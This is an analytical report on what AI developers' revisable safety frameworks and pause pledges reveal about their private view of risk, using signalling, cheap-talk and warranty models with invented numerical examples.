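# What revisable safety commitments reveal about an AI developer's private view of risk

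## Safety commitments, revision and signals

Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks. These documents explain which dangerous abilities the companies will test their models for and what protective steps they will take if the tests find any. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can, for the most part, revise them.

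An AI developer knows more about its models than outsiders do. Its staff see test results before publication, including some that the company never publishes. Its leaders also know how worried they are, such as whether they think the next model could help someone build a weapon or consider that fear overblown. Regulators, investors, rivals and the public can't observe any of this directly, so they have to infer what the company believes from what it says and does, including the safety commitments it publishes and later changes. How much a commitment or change reveals depends on whether a company with the opposite belief would have done the same thing, a question economists have studied since the 1970s.

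### What a framework promises

Many of the promises in a framework are if-then commitments, in which the developer agrees to take a stated protective step if a stated condition, the trigger, is met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors its use in real time.

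Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The trigger is a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. The ideal test would involve making real weapons,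 so developers use easier proxy tests instead. They can leave a buffer by acting when a model comes near the trigger.

The Carnegie Endowment primer lists as an advantage that people who disagree about AI risk can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks a dangerous ability is imminent expects to need real safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it is decades away, or will never come, expects to run some tests and do little else. Because both can sign comfortably, such commitments help build agreement, but they also make it hard to infer a developer's private view of risk from its signature.

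### Who can rewrite it

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the amendment clauses of twelve developers. None of the clauses METR quotes gives anyone outside the company a veto. Anthropic's was among the more formal. Under version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes and the board approved them, in consultation with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promised to publish the new text, with a log of the changes, before it took effect. OpenAI describes its framework as a living document and routes changes through an internal safety group and its standard decision process. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates, and the company publishes them "where appropriate". Magic, a company that builds coding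 models, requires board approval and outside advice before it raises its thresholds. Meta and Naver simply expect to update their policies.

Governments have begun to set rules for how developers revise their safety frameworks. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that supports compliance with the EU AI Act, requires signatories to keep a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed, and to give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Neither requires developers to get permission for a change.

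Developers can disclose little about what they revise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared the changes with what the developers had said about them. Where a developer had published some account, 64 percent of material changes did not appear in it clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30 percent on a laxer standard that gives credit for naming the commitment or its general class. Anthropic has published full marked-up comparisons since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The percentages deserve some caution because a language model did the first pass of the coding, Zhu individually adjudicated about a third of the rows, and no second person coded independently. Whatever the exact figure, a change that nobody notices does not harm the company's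 reputation.

### Why some acts inform and others do not

The standard theory of signalling starts with an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when an employer can infer productivity from education. In his example, one group of applicants is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Getting an amount of education y takes money, time and effort worth y for the first group, but only y/2 for the second. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else.

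A less productive applicant gets 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, and so doesn't study if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets 2 − y*/2 by studying, and so studies if y* is below 2. If the bar is set anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study. At y* = 1.5, for instance, studying gives a less productive applicant 0.5 and a more productive one 1.25, while not studying gives either of them 1.

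In this example, education teaches nothing the employer values. The employer learns something from it only because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing, however expensive the education was. People often forget this when they simply call a corporate promise "costly". An outsider needs to know how the cost of the promise differs between a worried company and an unworried one.

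Economists use the word "type" for a sender's combination of private beliefs and aims. An outcome is separating when different types make different choices, as in Spence's example, so the choice reveals the sender's type. It is pooling when all types make the same choice, so an observer learns nothing about the sender's type from it.

Spence's job market differs from the AI industry in ways that affect how well his result applies there. His applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and he noted that direct signalling costs serve the same function for them as reputation does for more prominent players. Frontier developers are prominent and deal with the same regulators, investors and recruits year after year, so much of what they stand to lose by misleading people is reputation. Spence's employer also learns, some time after hiring, how productive each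 person was, and corrects any mistaken beliefs. Outsiders seldom learn what a developer privately thought when it made a promise, and they have only a dozen or so published frameworks to learn from, compared with thousands of job applicants. Nobody therefore has the data to measure how often a worried company would make a given promise, so estimates of this are judgements.

### How far to update

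Most real signals fall somewhere between pooling and separating, and the likelihood ratio measures where. It is the probability of the observed choice under one belief divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule then gives the change in the observer's opinion:

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance, or odds of 3 to 7, that a developer is privately worried about its next model. A worried developer would make a certain binding promise with probability 60 percent, and an unworried one with probability 20 percent. If the developer makes the promise, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56 percent. If it declines, the likelihood ratio is 40/80 and the odds fall to 3 to 14, a probability of about 18 percent.

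If the promise were easy and popular, 95 percent of worried developers might make it, along with 90 percent of unworried ones. The ratio would then be barely above 1, and seeing the promise would raise the outsider's estimate only from 30 percent to 31. Seeing a developer decline would still lower the estimate to about 18 percent again, because an unworried developer is twice as likely to decline (10 percent against 5). When nearly everyone signs a pledge, most of the information it provides can therefore come from the refusals.

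### What free words can convey

Many statements cost nothing to make and nothing to take back. Economists call them cheap talk, and it would be natural to assume that they convey nothing. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that they can convey something, provided the interests of speaker and listener overlap enough. In their model a speaker knows a fact, the listener acts on what the speaker says, and the action affects both. The speaker never reveals the fact exactly. In equilibrium the speaker reveals only which of several ranges it falls in, and under further assumptions the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. (The original proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

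Suppose the risk from a model is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk warrants, the developer wants them looser by 0.1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rules and its preferred strictness. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure, since the regulator would expect it to understate the risk. But it can credibly report "low" for any risk up to 0.7 and "high" for any risk above that. The regulator then sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the developer would like strictness of 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent. It prefers the response to "low" when the risk is below 0.7 and the response to "high" when the risk is above 0.7, so it gains nothing by lying.

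If b is the gap between what the two sides want, the dividing point is 1/2 + 2b. It reaches 1 when b is 0.25, and at that gap or any larger one, words carry no information. When b is 0.02, five distinct messages are possible.

The ranges are also unequal. "Low" covers 70 percent of the possibilities and "high" only 30, so when a developer wants light regulation, its reassurances are less precise than its warnings. The pattern would reverse for a company that gains from sounding dangerous, perhaps because customers or investors take danger as a sign of power. To interpret a developer's statements about risk, an outsider first needs to judge whether the company gains from having the risk overstated or understated.

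### Tying hands and sinking costs

International relations scholars have studied a version of this problem that is closer to AI pledges. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, examined how a state's leader can convince a rival that a threat or commitment is real. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish the leader for abandoning, which carries no penalty unless the leader backs down. Or the leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which takes money immediately, whatever happens later. A developer that publicly promises to pause training is tying its hands, while money it has already spent on safety staff and testing is a sunk cost.

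In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying hands, although being able to do so increases the risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case, but left the reason as a puzzle. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) offers one answer. Mobilising troops costs money and also raises the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands, and bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes such acts. The no-bluffing result therefore depends on simplifying assumptions, and it would be a mistake to assume that it must hold for AI companies.

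A safety framework is mostly a hand-tying signal, credible because breaking it would hurt the developer, but it is a weak one. When a rival challenges a leader's threat, the leader must fight or publicly back down. A developer nearing the trigger in its framework can also amend the promise before reaching it. It then never breaks its word, and the only harm it suffers is whatever the revision does to its reputation, legal position, finances or staffing. The strength of a pledge is therefore limited by whichever would hurt the developer less, breaking it or amending it.

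Sunk costs have a different weakness as evidence. Strong security for model weights protects them from terrorists, but it also stops competitors from copying a very expensive product. A company that doesn't fear catastrophe therefore also has good reason to pay for it, which moves the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

### The idea reaches AI policy

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair: installment costs, which the sender commits to incurring over time, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front and can later recover. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

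In 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the same four mechanisms to AI. It classifies public commitments to test models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continuing checks on the use of AI chips as installment costs, and investments in more interpretable models as reducible costs. Two of its three case studies concern governments, and the third concerns companies releasing large language models. The report argues that governments and companies can lower the risk of dangerous misreading by choosing signals they could not go back on without losing something. It also warns that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that audiences may misread signals or see them where nobody intended any.

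Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, was more sceptical of promises. Rosenstock argues that anything observable about a developer can signal good conduct, but that a statement of ethical commitment does so only if it reliably tracks behaviour. The people who draft a company's principles may be sincere, and the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do. Rosenstock prefers signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, whereas a harmless frog can evolve the bright colours of a poisonous one. Once an audience rewards a signal, senders will find ways to produce it without the good conduct it stood for.

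Rosenstock even claims that no one can detect intentions. That seems stronger than the problem requires. An outsider can learn about a developer's beliefs from any act that is more common under one belief than under another, without detecting the belief directly. The point about sincere drafters is harder to answer. "What the developer believes" means the view that governs the company's decisions, and a framework may reflect the view of people who do not make those decisions.

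### From free to revise to impossible to revise

Pledges differ in how hard they are to undo. The easiest to undo is a statement of intent in a blog post, which the company can drop at any time. A framework that management can amend is harder, followed by one that needs board approval and public notice, and then a contract with a penalty. The hardest are fully irreversible commitments, which are rare and tend to be acts, such as deleting a model's weights. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended the cheap-talk model to messages that are costly to falsify, and found that as the cost becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. By analogy, a promise that costs almost nothing to revise should be about as informative as cheap talk.

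How firmly a pledge binds a developer depends partly on who can amend it. Requiring board approval makes amendment somewhat harder, though how much harder depends on whether the board ever disagrees with management. Requiring an outside body's consent would make it much harder.

The clarity of the trigger matters as much, because a company that can reinterpret a promise has no need to amend it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept its word. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds by saying they offer flexibility while the science is still developing. Magic uses scores on coding benchmarks, which are much easier to check but are only a rough proxy for danger, and it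 reserves the right to raise the threshold.

Without an outside verifier, even a precise trigger depends on the developer to announce that its own model has crossed it. Anthropic's version 2.2 provided for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing of models in some cases, "when available and feasible". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance.

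The last factor is the consequences of a breach. A developer that breaks a purely voluntary pledge faces mostly embarrassment and whatever response its staff and customers choose. California's law makes the consequences more serious by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, though they can still publish a different one. An escape clause makes them less serious. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include one that lets a developer stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building more capable models. A company that uses such a clause hasn't broken its commitment, and its decision may reflect its view of the rival more than its view of the danger.

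A developer may have honest reasons to keep its commitments easy to revise. The primer describes this work as experimenting and prototyping, and says many current tests and safeguards will probably look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A developer that cares a great deal about risk might therefore want room to fix a bad threshold, but one that wants room to abandon a good threshold could publish a very similar amendment. Timing helps a little to distinguish them, because a developer that wants to avoid what a commitment requires has most reason to amend it when the threshold is about to be reached, whereas one that has learned something can amend whenever it learns it.

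## How private beliefs affect the choice to be bound

A developer that promises to pause if a trigger occurs gives something up only if the trigger does occur and the developer would rather go ahead. How much it expects to give up depends on its private beliefs about how likely the trigger is and how much harm going ahead would do. It expects to give up more if it thinks the trigger is likely, but less if it thinks going ahead would do great harm, because it would then want to stop anyway. People describe developers with either belief as "worried about risk", so it is easy to misread a developer's decision to accept or refuse a firm commitment.

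A small model puts numbers on this. It is this report's own illustration, with invented figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

### What a pledge costs

Suppose a developer must decide today whether to promise to pause if its next model reaches a trigger. Five quantities matter:

- q is the developer's private probability that the model reaches the trigger.
- G is what the developer would gain by going ahead at that point.
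- h is the marginal harm, the extra harm it expects from its own decision to go ahead, given what rivals will do, in the same units as G.
- r is the revision cost, what it loses if it changes or breaks the promise.
- B is the benefit of having pledged, such as goodwill among regulators and recruits.

It helps to start from the moment the trigger arrives. A company that has promised nothing goes ahead if G is larger than h, and is better off by G − h. Otherwise it stops. A company that has pledged faces the same choice but must pay r to go ahead. If G − h is smaller than r, it keeps its word and loses G − h. If G − h is larger than r, it pays r and proceeds. If h is larger than G, it would have stopped without any promise and loses nothing. A single expression, min(max(G − h, 0), r), covers all of these cases. Multiplying by the chance of the trigger gives the expected cost:

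cost of the pledge = q × E[min(max(G − h, 0), r)]

E means an average over what the company does not yet know about h. The company signs if the cost is less than B.

The loss inside the brackets can never exceed r, so the whole cost is at most q × r. As r falls to zero, so does the cost, whatever a company believes about the trigger or the harm. Since q is at most 1, every company signs once r is below B, which makes an easily revised promise close to cheap talk.

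### Three developers

Let G be 10 and B be 2, and consider three companies.

The doubter (type 1) thinks the trigger is very unlikely (q = 0.05) and puts the marginal harm at only 2. The proceeder (type 2) also puts the harm at 2 but thinks the trigger is more likely than not (q = 0.6). The pauser (type 3) has the same q of 0.6 but puts the harm at 12, which is more than it could gain by going ahead.

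| Company | q | h | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 3 | Cost at r = 5 | Cost if unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter (type 1) | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Proceeder (type 2) | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Pauser (type 3) | 0.6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unbreakable pledge gives the doubter an expected loss of 0.05 × 8, or 0.4, so it signs. The proceeder's expected loss is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, so it refuses. The pauser would stop anyway, so it loses nothing by signing and also signs. The doubter, which thinks danger is remote, and the pauser, which is the most alarmed by it, therefore make the same choice.

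Suppose an outsider initially thinks the three types are equally likely and sees a company sign the unbreakable pledge. This rules out the proceeder and leaves the doubter and the pauser equally likely. The chance that the company expects the trigger falls from 67 percent to 50 percent, while the chance that it thinks the marginal harm is high rises from 33 percent to 50 percent. The signature is therefore evidence against the company having the first worry (a likelihood ratio of 1/2) and for its having the second (a ratio of 2). A refusal is much easier to interpret in this example, because only the proceeder refuses.

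Beyond these three types, any company accepts the unbreakable pledge when q × (G − h) is no more than 2. If it counts a harm of 2, it signs as long as it puts the trigger's probability at 25 percent or less. If it puts the probability at 60 percent, it signs only when it counts a harm of at least about 6.7. An outsider who sees a signature can infer that q × (G − h) is no more than 2, but needs other evidence to tell whether the company thinks the trigger is unlikely or counts a large harm.

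### Promises as warranties

A developer that doubts the risk can sign a binding commitment because it doesn't expect the commitment to constrain it, just as the maker of a reliable car can offer a generous warranty because it doesn't expect to pay out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out what buyers should infer from a warranty when they cannot judge the product for themselves.

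To illustrate Grossman's argument with numbers, suppose a product is worth 100 to the buyer if it works and 20 if it breaks. A full warranty pays 80 on a breakdown, so the buyer ends up with 100 either way and doesn't need to know how reliable the product is. Now suppose a seller offers to pay only 40 on a breakdown and takes 10 off the price. If the product breaks 5 percent of the time, the smaller warranty saves the seller 2 on average, which is less than the price cut. If it breaks 60 percent of the time, the seller saves 24 on average and gains 14 after the price cut. Only someone selling unreliable goods gains from the offer, so a sensible buyer turns it down. In his model, every seller, good or bad, ends up offering a full warranty.

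Grossman distinguished this from signalling in Spence's sense. In Spence's 1977 warranty model, better firms offer larger warranties, and buyers can learn from a warranty only if they know the statistical relationship between warranties and quality. Grossman's buyers don't need that record, because they only ask who would gain from the offer in front of them. Someone reading a safety framework is closer to the position of Grossman's buyers, since they have little record to go on.

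Grossman's conclusion that every seller offers full cover does not carry over to AI developers. His buyer walks away from anything less, so a seller who refuses full cover sells nothing. A developer that refuses to bind itself still sells its models and gives up only B. In the example, B would have to exceed 4.8 before the proceeder signed. Warranty theory also has no equivalent of the pauser, which would be a seller that paid for repairs whether or not it had promised to. Real sellers do not quite follow the theory either. Grossman was surprised that they don't use warranties more, since patients usually cannot buy health insurance from their doctors, or householders theft insurance from the firms that sell them burglar alarms.

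He made a related argument about silence. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six, buyers can infer that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, so sellers disclose everything. This argument depends on buyers being able to count the apples afterwards. Nobody can check later what probability a developer's leaders had in mind when they wrote a framework, so it would be a mistake to assume the worst whenever a developer leaves out its own estimate.

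### Clauses that give bad news

Asking for insurance can give the opposite impression from offering a warranty. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, describes a professional athlete who asks his employer for extra health insurance. The employer may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that he isn't feeling well and offer a lower salary, so the athlete might do better to leave the clause out. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, modeled such gaps formally. When clauses cost something to draft or enforce, she showed, an incomplete contract can signal what type of party is offering it, and private information leads to more gaps than there would be if both sides knew everything.

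A clause about pausing describes circumstances in which a company's revenue from a new model stops. If the clause is precise, investors may conclude that the company expects those circumstances. Suppose their reaction lowers the company's payoff by 2.5, while goodwill from everyone else raises it by 2. B is then −0.5, and no company signs. Even the pauser stays silent, though it would lose nothing from the promise itself, so observers can't tell it from the proceeder.

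Whether investors would react this way depends on whether they see the clause as a warranty or as a request for insurance. If they knew that the company was one of the three in the example, an unbreakable pledge would reassure them, because it makes it less likely that the company expects the trigger to be met. They would take the pledge as bad news if they thought that only a company expecting to stop would write the conditions down, perhaps because its leaders want a published reason to give shareholders when it does. Neither reading is unreasonable, and different audiences may read the same clause differently.

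Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, doubt that private information fully explains missing clauses, because it usually distorts a clause without removing it. Insurers, for example, may offer low-risk customers only partial cover to separate them from high-risk ones. Spier also needed a fixed cost of writing or enforcing clauses to explain why one would be left out altogether. If that is right, a developer afraid of signalling bad news should more often write a weak or vague clause than omit it. Several published frameworks do contain such clauses, although vagueness has many other causes.

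Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart explain why a contract might omit a term even when neither side has a secret. A family hires a nanny at $15 an hour and considers adding a late fee of $30. The fee would settle arguments about late evenings, but the nanny might then expect $30 for weekend work too, where the family thinks $15 is fair. It may be better to leave the fee out and negotiate when the need arises. A developer might similarly hesitate to publish an exact threshold for biological weapons if it expects critics to demand the same threshold for cyberattacks, where it fits badly. Rasmusen's own explanation is that contracts take effort to read. People reject complicated clauses that they can't easily check, so nobody proposes them. Each of these reasons makes an omission more likely whatever the developer privately believes, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

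### When the promise is easy to revise

If the revision cost r is only 0.5, all three companies in the example sign. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every comparison between them, so the outsider's view doesn't change. The proceeder declines to sign only when 0.6 × r exceeds 2, which means r must be above about 3.3. Even then, the pledge may not restrain every company that signs it. At r = 5, the doubter signs at an expected cost of 0.25, but if the trigger arrived it would revise the pledge and go ahead, since proceeding is worth 8 to it. The pledge restrains the doubter only if r is above 8.

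A weak pledge can still give outsiders information later. Suppose r is 0.5, the trigger arrives, and outsiders can see that it has. The pauser keeps its promise, while the doubter and the proceeder each accept the loss of 0.5 and revise. A revision then shows that the company puts the marginal harm below 9.5. If the companies' own probabilities were accurate, the trigger was twelve times as likely to arrive for the proceeder as for the doubter, so the outsider's estimate that the company is the proceeder rises to about 92 percent. These inferences depend on outsiders knowing that the trigger has arrived, so a quiet amendment made beforehand is much harder to interpret.

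A firm pledge, on the other hand, lets outsiders learn more from ordinary conduct. In *Signaling with Commitment*, Boleslavsky and Shadmehr (2025) study a sender that fixes a rule for its behaviour before learning the facts. Their example is an organisation that receives complaints, some valid and some not. It would always rather dismiss a complaint than pay for a remedy, even if donors or customers then punish it. Without a binding rule, it dismisses every complaint, so outsiders learn nothing from a dismissal.

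Suppose outsiders think 70 percent of complaints are invalid and punish a dismissal unless they are at least 80 percent sure the complaint was invalid. If the organisation can bind itself to remedy 12.5 percent of all complaints, choosing only valid ones, then 80 percent of the dismissed complaints are invalid, and its dismissals become believable enough that outsiders stop punishing them. Suppose also that a dismissal is worth 1 to the organisation, a remedy is worth 0, and punishment subtracts 0.5. The organisation then averages 0.875 under the rule and 0.5 without it, so it is better off binding itself.

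If a developer cannot release a model that has reached the trigger, each release is evidence that the model did not reach it. If outsiders initially see a 60 percent chance that a model has reached the trigger, they can lower it to zero after a release under an unbreakable pledge, assuming the tests are sound. They should stay at 60 percent if the proceeder releases the model under a pledge with a penalty of 0.5 for revision and they don't know whether it revised the pledge. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about a developer's models from a pledge even if signing it revealed little about the developer's beliefs.

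### Keeping room to learn

The pauser in the example is certain that going ahead would do more harm than good, but few people are that sure about a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a careful developer thinks h is equally likely to turn out to be 12 or 4 once it has tested the model and its safeguards. It would stop if h were 12, but if h were 4 it would want to go ahead, and an unbreakable pledge would make it lose 6. The loss averages 3 across the two outcomes, so the expected loss from signing is 1.8 if q is 0.6 and 2.4 if q is 0.8. With B at 2, the developer signs in the first case and refuses in the second, so thinking the trigger more likely makes it less willing to bind itself.

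Part of that cost comes from uncertainty. If the same developer knew that h would be 8, the average of 12 and 4, the pledge would cost only 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and the developer would sign. The other 0.8 is option value, the value of being able to learn more and then go ahead if the news is good or stop if it is bad. The developer has this value only if it keeps both choices open.

A refusal to accept an unbreakable promise is therefore weak evidence of indifference to harm. A moderate revision cost can distinguish the companies better. At r = 4, the careful developer with q at 0.8 would have an expected loss of 1.6 and would sign, since it loses at most 4 when h turns out low. The proceeder would have an expected loss of 0.6 × 4, or 2.4, and would refuse. Both would refuse if the same promise were unbreakable. These figures come from one invented example, in which the useful range of r is narrow,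 between about 3.3 and 5. But they suggest that the firmest promise isn't always the most revealing, especially when the science is changing quickly.

### When rivals will go ahead anyway

The model uses marginal harm, h, whereas most public discussion is about total risk, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If its rivals hold back and it goes ahead alone, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent, so h is 12. If its rivals go ahead regardless, it puts the chance at 20 percent without its own model and 22 percent with it, so h is 2. The increase is small because a malicious user needs only one capable model and could already get one elsewhere. The total danger is greater in the second case, but the company would prevent much less harm by holding back.

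A company with the same fears can therefore behave as a pauser or a proceeder, depending on what it expects its rivals to do. When q is 0.6, it refuses the unbreakable pledge if it thinks the chance that rivals will go ahead is above about 42 percent. If it believes it is more careful than they are, it may think that its presence at the frontier reduces the danger, which would make h negative. At h = −3, the pledge leaves it worse off by 7.8, a far larger loss than for a company that hardly thinks about catastrophe. Anthropic has used an argument about rivals to explain removing its own pledge to pause.

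Any company that wants to go ahead can make this argument, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The argument also assumes that rivals will act the same way whether or not the company pauses. Suppose instead that if this company paused, there would be a 30 percent chance that its rivals paused too. Pausing would then leave a 14 percent risk of catastrophe, against 22 percent if everyone goes ahead, and h would be 8 instead of 2. The loss from the pledge would be 1.2, and the company would sign. In this example, a chance of about 23 percent that rivals follow is enough to change its decision. Much of the disagreement about unilateral pauses is about how likely rivals are to follow, and a company's published view of that chance deserves as much scrutiny as its view of the danger.

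An escape clause that applies when rivals go ahead, of the kind Karnofsky suggested, changes which companies stand to lose much from a pledge. Suppose the pledge is to pause unless rivals go ahead, and there is an even chance that they will. A company that counts a harm of 12 when rivals hold back loses nothing by signing, since it would pause in that case anyway. A company that counts a harm of 2 whatever rivals do would expect to lose 0.6 × 0.5 × 8, or 2.4, and would refuse. The weaker pledge therefore separates two companies that would both have refused an unconditional one. It stops separating them when the chance that rivals go ahead passes about 58 percent, because the pledge would then bind so rarely that the second company would sign too.

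### Warnings that rivals distrust

A worried developer could try to change its rivals' plans by showing them its evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines why this might fail. It models two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting signs of danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab benefits when its warning slows a rival down, so the rival may suspect the lab of exaggerating the risk.

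The paper finds that the labs can fall into what it calls a hysteresis trap. Because they fear losing their place in the race, they set their risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. It also finds that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

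A warning is more persuasive when a rival can verify the evidence behind it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is serious. It expects a lab to issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the danger is serious and 60 percent of the time if it isn't, since a false alarm might slow a competitor. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a warning raises the rival's estimate only to 39 percent. If the rival could check the evidence well enough to reduce the false-alarm rate from 60 to 10 percent, the ratio would be 9 and a warning would raise its estimate to 79 percent.

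This theoretical result about two labs helps explain how several worried companies could all behave like proceeders. Each would stop if the others did, but none can convince the others that the danger is real, so each correctly expects its own pause to achieve little. An outsider looking only at their decisions would underestimate how worried they are. The result doesn't measure how often real developers distrust each other.

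### The same company under more pressure

Outsiders tend to trust a company more after it keeps a difficult promise, but keeping that promise can also make the next one harder to keep. *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers* (Masson and Drazen, 1994) models a government that keeps its exchange rate fixed in good times but devalues if unemployment rises above some level. In earlier models, a government that accepted hardship to defend its currency showed that it was tough, and people believed it more afterwards. But defending the currency can raise unemployment, and high unemployment tends to persist, so the government begins the next period closer to the point at which it would devalue. A tough policy now may therefore make the later promise less believable.

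Masson and Drazen found support for this in the gap between French and German interest rates, which tends to widen when investors fear that the franc will lose value against the mark. Their evidence covers only one pair of currencies, and the effect may differ in size for AI companies, but the model can easily reproduce the mechanism. Suppose the pauser, with h at 12 and G at 10, reaches a trigger and stops. Its rivals take customers while it waits. By the next trigger it badly needs a new product, and going ahead is worth 14. If r is 1, it now gains 2 by proceeding and loses 1 by revising its commitment, so it proceeds. Outsiders who saw it stop the first time correctly concluded that it took the harm seriously, but they can't rely on it to stop again.

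The same reasoning applies to a company that drops a promise. Its finances or competitive position may have changed while its estimate of the harm stayed the same. An outsider would need some idea of how G had changed to infer a change of belief from the revision.

*Tough Policies, Incredible Policies?* (Neut and Velasco, 2003) showed that a larger penalty for breaking promises can make matters worse when a government sometimes has no choice but to break them. Suppose that after a bad shock a government owes 100 and can raise at most 90 in taxes. It has to cover the remaining 10 by devaluing, which reduces the real value of what it owes. If breaking its promise also costs public money, say 5, it must cover 15, which requires a larger devaluation. Lenders who foresee this expect more devaluation from a government with a heavier penalty. Neut and Velasco had in mind Argentina, which kept a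 rigid currency board from 1991 until abandoning it in 2002 at enormous cost.

A developer could be in a similar position if it promised safeguards by a set date and then found that nobody knew how to build them. A large fine would come out of the same budget as the work on the safeguards. This concern applies to promises a company may be unable to keep. It applies much less to a promise to pause, which a company can nearly always keep if it is willing to accept the loss.

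### Changing leaders and rising stakes

Signalling models usually assume that the sender's type stays the same. But a company's type can change, because leaders leave, boards change and the people who remain change their minds. States have the same difficulty, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the type shift problem. The paper asks whether the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, if it gained a large enough lead to do so. One difficulty is that a state's intentions can change with its personnel, or because the same people want different things once they have more power, so a signal that would be credible from a fixed type may fail.

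Even modest turnover matters over a few years. Suppose an outsider is certain today that a company is a pauser, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that proceeders take control for good. After three years, the chance that proceeders are in charge is about 27 percent. A framework that perfectly reflected its drafters' views would then be a poorer guide to the company's current beliefs, even if its text had not changed. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy between states helps because it refreshes the evidence about their current aims. A new chief executive's public reaffirmation of an old safety commitment may do something similar, although such a statement is easy to make.

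A possible change of leadership also gives careful leaders a reason to bind themselves, which weighs against the value of keeping room to learn. Suppose the present leaders put the harm at 30 and the chance that proceeders will be running the company when the trigger arrives at 27 percent. With q at 0.6, an unbreakable pledge avoids an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.27 × 20, or about 3.2, which is more than the whole public benefit B. Leaders who distrust their successors may therefore accept a pledge that others, equally afraid of catastrophe, would refuse because they distrust their own forecasts.

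Patell and Guest call the other difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial compared with what the state could gain once it has far more power. In the model, G grows while r stays the same. Suppose the penalty for breaking the pledge is 15. When G is 10 and h is 12, the pauser doesn't want to proceed. If a more capable model raises G to 40, proceeding is worth 28 after subtracting the harm, and the company would accept the penalty of 15. An outsider who judged the pledge by the size of its penalty at signing would have thought it secure.

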